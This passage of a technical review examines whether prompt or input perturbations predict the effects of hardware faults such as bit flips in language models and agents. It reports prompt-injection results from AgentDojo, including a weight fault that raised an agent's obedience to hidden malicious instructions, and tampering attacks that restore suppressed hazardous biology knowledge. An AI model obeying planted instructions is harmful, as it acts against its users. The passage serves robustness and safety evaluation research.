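These studies show that sensitivity to a disturbance can flag doubtful answers. Predicting fault damage is a different task, because a fault test would leave out adversarial images and hallucinations, where the network's answer is already wrong without a fault.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A detector flags 150 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. A weight fault then breaks 40 of the right answers. If flagged right answers are no more likely to break than unflagged ones, about 4 of those 40 were flagged, so the detector finds about 10% of the new errors, compared with 75% of the existing ones.

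The disturbances in these studies are also milder than many faults. Wang and colleagues discarded every mutant that lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' main example, accuracy on GSM8K was 24.1% with the noise and 23.6% without it. When they instead set 1% of the outputs of the upper MLP layers to zero, accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1% to 67.5%.

To test the stronger claim, a researcher could take only the inputs that the intact network gets right, rank them by how little input noise they tolerate, and then inject faults. An AUROC would show whether the less tolerant inputs tend to fail under faults, and Cohen's kappa could measure how well the failures under noise match those under faults at a chosen strength. The researcher should also compare this ranking with one based on the margin, which takes only a single undisturbed run to obtain if the network's scores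 are available. If the margin alone reaches an AUROC of 0.80 and the noise test reaches 0.81, the noise test adds almost no predictive value.

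## What is known about language models

A language model uses the tokens it has already generated to generate the next one. Some brief faults only change one token, and a tester can imitate these by changing that token in the text, without changing the model's internals. Faults in the model's weights are much harder to imitate, and the evidence on whether altered prompts predict their effects is indirect.

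### How a fault spreads through an answer

The key-value cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in every block. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt, then scores every token in its vocabulary and picks the first token of the answer. It adds that token's keys and values to the cache before it picks the next token.

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are in 3 boxes that each hold 6 rows of 8. It should write "6 × 8 = 48" and then "3 × 48 = 144". A brief activation fault could make it write 46 instead of 48. The fault is over by the next step, but the incorrect 46 is now part of the model's input, so it may continue with "3 × 46 = 138".

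A tester can create the same wrong input by running an intact model and replacing 48 with 46. If the fault occurred after the last block had stored its key and value, for example in the output layer, it changed only the scores. Forcing the same wrong token then reproduces the rest of the answer exactly, if the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the fault occurred in block 10 of 32, blocks 11 to 32 also stored wrong keys and values for that position, and the model reads them at every later step. The intact model's cache doesn't contain these errors.

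A flipped weight bit stays active throughout, so in the example the damaged weight would also take part in multiplying 3 by 46 and in any attempt to check the result. A model with a forced token or an altered prompt still has intact weights, so it has a better chance of correcting the mistake. Dherin and colleagues showed that added text can have the same effect as a weight change, but the equivalent weight change differs from token to token.

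| Internal fault | Closest substitute | What the substitute gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief error in the output layer | Force the same wrong token | Nothing, if token choice is deterministic |
| Brief error in a middle block while the model writes | Force the same wrong token | Leaves the cache intact |
| Brief error in a middle block while the model reads the prompt | Change a word in the prompt | Also changes the cache in earlier blocks |
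| Flipped weight bit | Shift the output scores at every step | Doesn't adapt to each token as the fault's effect does |

### One bit flip at different stages

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how much the timing of a fault matters. They used their fault injector, LLMFI, to test three open models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B) on 13 tasks. They ran ten trials per question, each flipping one bit at a random location in the model. Activation faults lasted for one calculation, while weight faults lasted until the end of the answer.

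On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models answered 76.31% correctly on average without faults. When faults occurred as the model produced its first token, accuracy fell to 73.41% for activation faults and 75.82% for weight faults. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the models solved 42.43% without faults. Faults during prompt processing lowered accuracy to 40.18% for activation faults and 38.23% for weight faults, so weight faults did more harm than activation faults, the opposite of the ARC result.

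The table gives the average loss in percentage points for both tasks at every stage.

| Task and stage | Activation fault | Weight fault |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, prompt processing | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| ARC, first token | 2.90 | 0.49 |
| ARC, later tokens | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval, prompt processing | 2.25 | 4.20 |
| HumanEval, first token | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| HumanEval, later tokens | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Whether weight faults or activation faults do more harm can depend on both the stage and the task. On ARC, weight faults do more harm during prompt processing, but activation faults do more harm at the first token. On HumanEval, weight faults do more harm at the first token. All three models show the same order as the averages in both stages, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

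Huang and colleagues explain the difference by the length of the answer. In a multiple-choice task, the first token is usually the answer, so an activation error at that step can change the answer directly, while a weight fault that begins there has few later tokens to affect. A program can run to hundreds of tokens, which gives a lasting weight fault many more chances to cause an error. The size of the error probably matters too. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation can multiply the whole activation by 65,536, whereas the same flip in a weight multiplies only one of the thousands of products that make up an activation.

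No single prompt test could match the effects of both activation faults and weight faults. At the first-token stage, activation faults lower HumanEval scores by about 1.4 times as many points as ARC scores, while weight faults lower them by about ten times as many. If a prompt test lowered ARC scores by 2 points and HumanEval scores by 3, its ratio would be close to the one for activation faults, but using it to predict the effects of weight faults would greatly underestimate the drop on HumanEval.

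Some of the more detailed results should be read with caution. Flipping the top exponent bit during prompt processing lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 62.79%. Flips at other positions gave accuracies from 80.46% to 92.89%, but Phi scored only 84.00% without a fault in the main experiment. Bit flips are unlikely to raise accuracy by nearly nine points, so the two experiments may have used different questions or too few trials.

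### Forced tokens and shifted scores

Forcing a wrong token shows how much damage a token error does, but not how often a fault causes one. To a first approximation, the share of faults at a given step that spoil the answer is

(share of faults that change the token) × (share of changed tokens that spoil the answer)

If 10% of faults change the token and 80% of these changes spoil the answer, then 8% of faults spoil the answer. A forced-token test measures only the 80%, so treating its result as the failure rate would overstate the danger tenfold. Measuring the 10% requires fault injection. The forced token should also be one that faults produce, because a nearly correct number and an unrelated word can affect the rest of the answer very differently.

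The effect of a fault can depend on when it occurs within an answer. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from step 4 to step 64 of one answer to a school mathematics problem. At most steps, the answer stayed right in nearly all trials, but at two steps accuracy dropped by up to 10 points. They suspect that these two steps produce tokens on which later reasoning depends, such as a number used in a calculation. A test that forces tokens at random positions would mostly miss such steps.

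The approximation also leaves out damage to the cache. Huang and colleagues tried a safeguard in which the model generates its first token twice from the same cache and compares the results. This caught 82.20% of the harmful activation faults during prompt processing and at the first token. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both attempts could produce the same error. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that arithmetic errors did more harm while LLaMA-2-7B processed a prompt than while it wrote the answer, which they attribute to the cache.

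A tester could shift the output scores at every step instead of forcing a single token, so that the perturbation at least lasts as long as a weight fault. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) examined how closely such shifts can match random noise in all the weights of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used gradients to estimate how the noise would shift each token's score if the scores changed in proportion to the changes in the weights. They then checked how many of the changes that the noise made to the top-scoring token also appeared in the estimates.

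| Standard deviation of the weight noise | Token changes reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

So slight noise in the weights acts mainly through score shifts that the gradient can predict. But a tester needs the weights to calculate these shifts, and they differ at every step. And if the approximation already fails at a noise level of 0.006, it won't predict the effect of the worst bit flips, such as one that turns 0.02 into 1,311.

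Dufour and colleagues also tried a simpler perturbation that needs no access to the weights. They added a random bonus or penalty to each token's score and kept it the same for every step and question. To raise accuracy, they generated many perturbed versions of the model, kept those that did best on a small set of problems, and had them vote on each answer. In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the same procedure with weight noise. This doesn't show that the two perturbations do equal damage, because the selection step discards the most damaged versions.

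### Late layers, inactive experts and longer prompts

An altered prompt enters at the first block and passes through all the others, while a fault can occur in one of the last blocks. When Huang and colleagues injected activation faults into one block of Phi at a time during the first-token stage, its accuracy on ARC was between 81.26% and 82.21% for the first 29 blocks and between 80.16% and 80.39% for the last three. They suggest that later blocks partly correct an error from an earlier one, whereas an error in the last blocks reaches the output almost directly. If so, later blocks also partly correct the errors caused by an altered prompt, and a prompt test understates the effect of late faults.

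Xie and colleagues found the opposite pattern in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, where earlier blocks were more vulnerable. They injected errors during prompt processing, at a given error rate instead of one per trial, and into the results of 8-bit integer arithmetic. The prompt-processing stage may explain part of the difference, because an error in an early block can then corrupt the cache of every block after it, while an error in the last block can corrupt only that block's cache. Anyone claiming that late layers are the most fragile therefore needs to specify the stage.

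The two groups agree on one weak point, the projection at the end of each MLP, which reduces the MLP's many activations to the number the block normally uses. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to this reduction, which concentrates errors in fewer numbers. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the normalisation that follows, which rescales all the activations by their overall spread. One huge error increases that spread and so shrinks all the other activations. Both explanations are consistent with the projection being a weak point. A reworded prompt is unlikely to have the same effect as a huge error, because the activations it produces are usually within the normal range.

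Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. Huang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts version of Phi with 41.9 billion parameters. A weight fault during prompt processing lowered its ARC score by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary version, probably because many faults hit experts that the question didn't use. A reworded question might use a faulty expert that the original didn't. The router, which chooses the experts, makes up less than 0.1% of the parameters, but one error there can send tokens to the wrong experts and severely reduce accuracy.

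The prompt also affects how well a model tolerates faults. Huang and colleagues varied the number of worked examples before each ARC question from zero to ten and injected activation faults at the first token. With more examples, Phi's accuracy under faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. If accuracy without faults was about 85% throughout, the examples reduced the drop in accuracy from roughly 7 points to 3. The examples may help by widening the prediction margin, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure this.

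A comparison of prompt changes with faults should therefore start from the same prompts in both tests. Someone who tests rewording on questions without examples and faults on questions with ten examples would mistake the effect of the examples for a difference between rewording and faults. Removing examples is also an input perturbation. In this experiment it had little effect on the intact model but made the model noticeably more vulnerable to faults, which an input test would not show.

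### When the model acts as an agent

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a program that searches a mailbox or makes a payment, reads the response and decides what to do next. This gives it a chance to notice and repair its own mistakes. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of weight faults in 6,814 agent runs, more than 4,300 of which had a fault. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits of one random weight and left them flipped throughout. They chose two bits because the error correction in many graphics processors can repair a single flip.

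In AgentDojo, a set of tasks that require several tool calls, the faulty runs contained two kinds of obvious error. One was a malformed tool call, such as one with missing or invalid arguments. Agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs with this error, depending on the model. Some noticed that the intended change had not happened and tried again, and others checked their call against the tool's required format and corrected it.

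The other error was a "token storm", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from this, but none got another turn, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A different program could restart the turn, but the damaged weight would remain and might cause another storm.

On HomeBench, a set of smart-home commands, faults lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and raised average output by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across all the benchmarks, runs with token storms produced 96% of the additional tokens, so most of the extra output came from failures that no agent repaired. Rubey and colleagues attribute the extra output to recovery, but HomeBench gives the model only one turn and therefore no tool response from which to recover.

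The changes in accuracy are less certain. Qwen3.8-27B completed 57.0% of its AgentDojo tasks with faults and 51.0% without. Random damage is unlikely to improve an agent's score by six points, so much of this difference is probably variation between runs. Rubey and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of faults from this variation needs more rigorous statistics. The HomeBench result comes from more runs, but it also needs a confidence interval.

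Averages can also hide a dangerous fault. AgentDojo measures how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Across random faults, this rate barely changed for Qwen3.6-27B, from 32.7% to 32.5%. Rubey and colleagues then repeated all the tasks with one fault that had made the agent obey such instructions. The rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the agent completed its ordinary tasks as well as before. They picked the fault because it had done harm, so it isn't typical. But it shows that results from testing an intact model against malicious inputs may not hold once two of its bits have flipped.

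### Perturbing tools instead of weights

Other researchers test agents by making tools fail or return wrong information. Rubey and colleagues point out that these disturbances differ from faults in a model's weights in where they originate and how long they last. A tool test can still show what an agent does after a mistake if the tester changes the right part of the exchange.

Suppose an agent should pay a bill of 250 euros, but a weight fault makes it pay 25. A tester can imitate this fault by altering the agent's call on its way to the tool, which is an output perturbation. The tool then pays 25 and reports 25, leaving the agent with the same problem that the fault would have caused. The tester should also put the altered call into the agent's record of its actions, or the agent will see a request for 250 and attribute the error to the tool. Altering the tool's response instead would imitate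 the fault poorly, because the tool would pay 250 and report 25, and an intact agent might then send another 225 and pay too much.

To test whether an agent can find and fix a malformed call, the tester also has to place one in the record, ideally copied from a run with a real fault. If the tester only returned an error message after a valid call, an agent that checked the call against the required format would find nothing wrong.

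Tests that alter or answer a model's tool calls can't reproduce a token storm, in which the model repeats a token up to the output limit, because the model never makes a call. A tester could force the repetition, but that would impose the failure without showing how often faults cause it.

| Effect of a weight fault | Altered tool response | Altered tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | Error message, but no mistake for the agent to find | Yes |
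| Valid call with a wrong value | Wrong report, but the right action | Yes |
| Token storm | No | No |
| Damage that persists in later steps | No | No |

Even a well-chosen change to a tool call leaves the agent's weights intact. The recovery rates of 3.3% to 25.9% come from agents whose weights were damaged both when they made a mistake and when they tried to repair it. An intact agent would probably recover more often, so a test that changes only tool calls would tend to overstate fault tolerance. A researcher could measure the difference by copying the malformed calls from faulty runs into fault-free ones and comparing the recovery rates.

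### From internal changes to unseen input attacks

Researchers have tested the opposite prediction, from internal changes to inputs, more systematically. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether attacks on a model's weights or activations show how vulnerable it is to input attacks that nobody has tried yet. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods that suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They had 65 models in total: eight versions from each method and one model released by other researchers.

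The researchers tested each model with five input attacks and six attacks on its weights or activations. They measured how much each attack raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge. The models' training had not included any of the input attacks, so these attacks stood in for unknown ones.

Some internal changes, including altering activations, pruning and further training on harmless text, gave results that correlated with those of the input attacks. Che and colleagues also predicted each model's worst result under the input attacks from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 (about 59% of the variation explained) when all four were input attacks and 0.83 (about 69%) when they could include internal ones. If they reported the best set of four in each case, part of this gain may come from having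 more sets to choose from.

A stricter check used an input attack by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers who trained the models had no access to this attack. The correlations were weaker, but those for pruning and harmless training remained. Neither pruning nor harmless training is meant to restore the suppressed knowledge, so both are somewhat closer to accidental damage than the other internal attacks are. But unlike a random fault, pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least.

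The 65 models are also not fully independent, because most come in groups of eight from the same training run. Che and colleagues therefore don't treat their p-values as formal tests. They also ran a smaller study of nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no clear correlation between internal and input attacks in that study, and they attribute this to the small sample.

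Because correlation is symmetric, these results also give some hope that input tests can predict the effects of internal changes. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the weights on relevant text, did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attack on 60. The internal attack therefore usually gave a cautious upper estimate of what the input attacks could achieve, but the input attacks could greatly understate the effect of an internal one. For the suppression method with the best overall score, the strongest input attack raised the test score from 26% to 28%, while the strongest internal attack raised it to 66%.

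The input attacks were also poor predictors of how the methods ranked under internal attacks. Across the best versions of the eight methods, the gains from the strongest input attack and the strongest internal attack have a rank correlation of only about 0.3, calculated from the paper's rounded scores. With only eight methods, this is compatible with no relationship.

These results don't transfer directly to hardware faults. Most of the internal attacks search for changes that restore particular knowledge, while random bit flips are untargeted and usually have no effect. Che and colleagues also measured the return of an ability rather than a loss of accuracy.

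### Altered prompts and weight noise in the same models

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Smaller = Weaker?*, a study of code generation. They compared each of 12 models from four families with its quantised version, which stores the weights with fewer bits. For the input test, they altered the prompts by capitalising random letters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. For the internal test, they added random noise to the weights at five strengths.

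Overall, the quantised versions did better on both tests. They lost less accuracy than the originals in 51.59% of the prompt comparisons and more in 42.86%. They also generally resisted weight noise better, especially when the noise was stronger. In three of the models, however, the two tests mostly favoured different versions, which the totals don't show.

| Model | More robust to altered prompts | More robust to weight noise |
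|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original | Quantised |
| StarCoder2-7B | Original, in most cases | Quantised |
| CodeGen-2B | Quantised, in 9 of 12 cases | Original |

A team that used altered prompts to choose between the two versions of these models would often pick the one that tolerates weight noise less well. The two tests agree for some other models, such as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose quantised version did better in both.

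The results for individual prompts are noisy because HumanEval has only 164 problems. Fang and colleagues divide the original model's loss by the quantised model's loss, so a value above 1 favours the quantised version, but a ratio of 6 can mean that the original lost six problems and the quantised version lost one. The noise test may have a more serious flaw, because Fang and colleagues added noise only to parameters that can receive gradients, and software often excludes weights stored as integers from this group. If it did so here, the noise missed most of the quantised models' weights, and those models would look more robust than they are.

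Researchers have also begun to examine what altered prompts do inside a model. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) divides a model's internal features into a core group and a variant group. On a set of easy science questions, polite wording increased the activation of the variant features by about 108%, and random changes increased it by about 155%. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) examines whether deliberately harmful word substitutions leave different internal traces from random substitutions made at the same rate. Both papers compare kinds of prompt change. Taking the same measurements on a model with a flipped bit would show whether any of these changes has internal effects similar to those of a fault.

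None of these studies reports how well a language model's losses under altered prompts predict its losses under hardware faults. Fang and colleagues come closest, but they used Gaussian and uniform noise, which is a poor substitute for bit flips.
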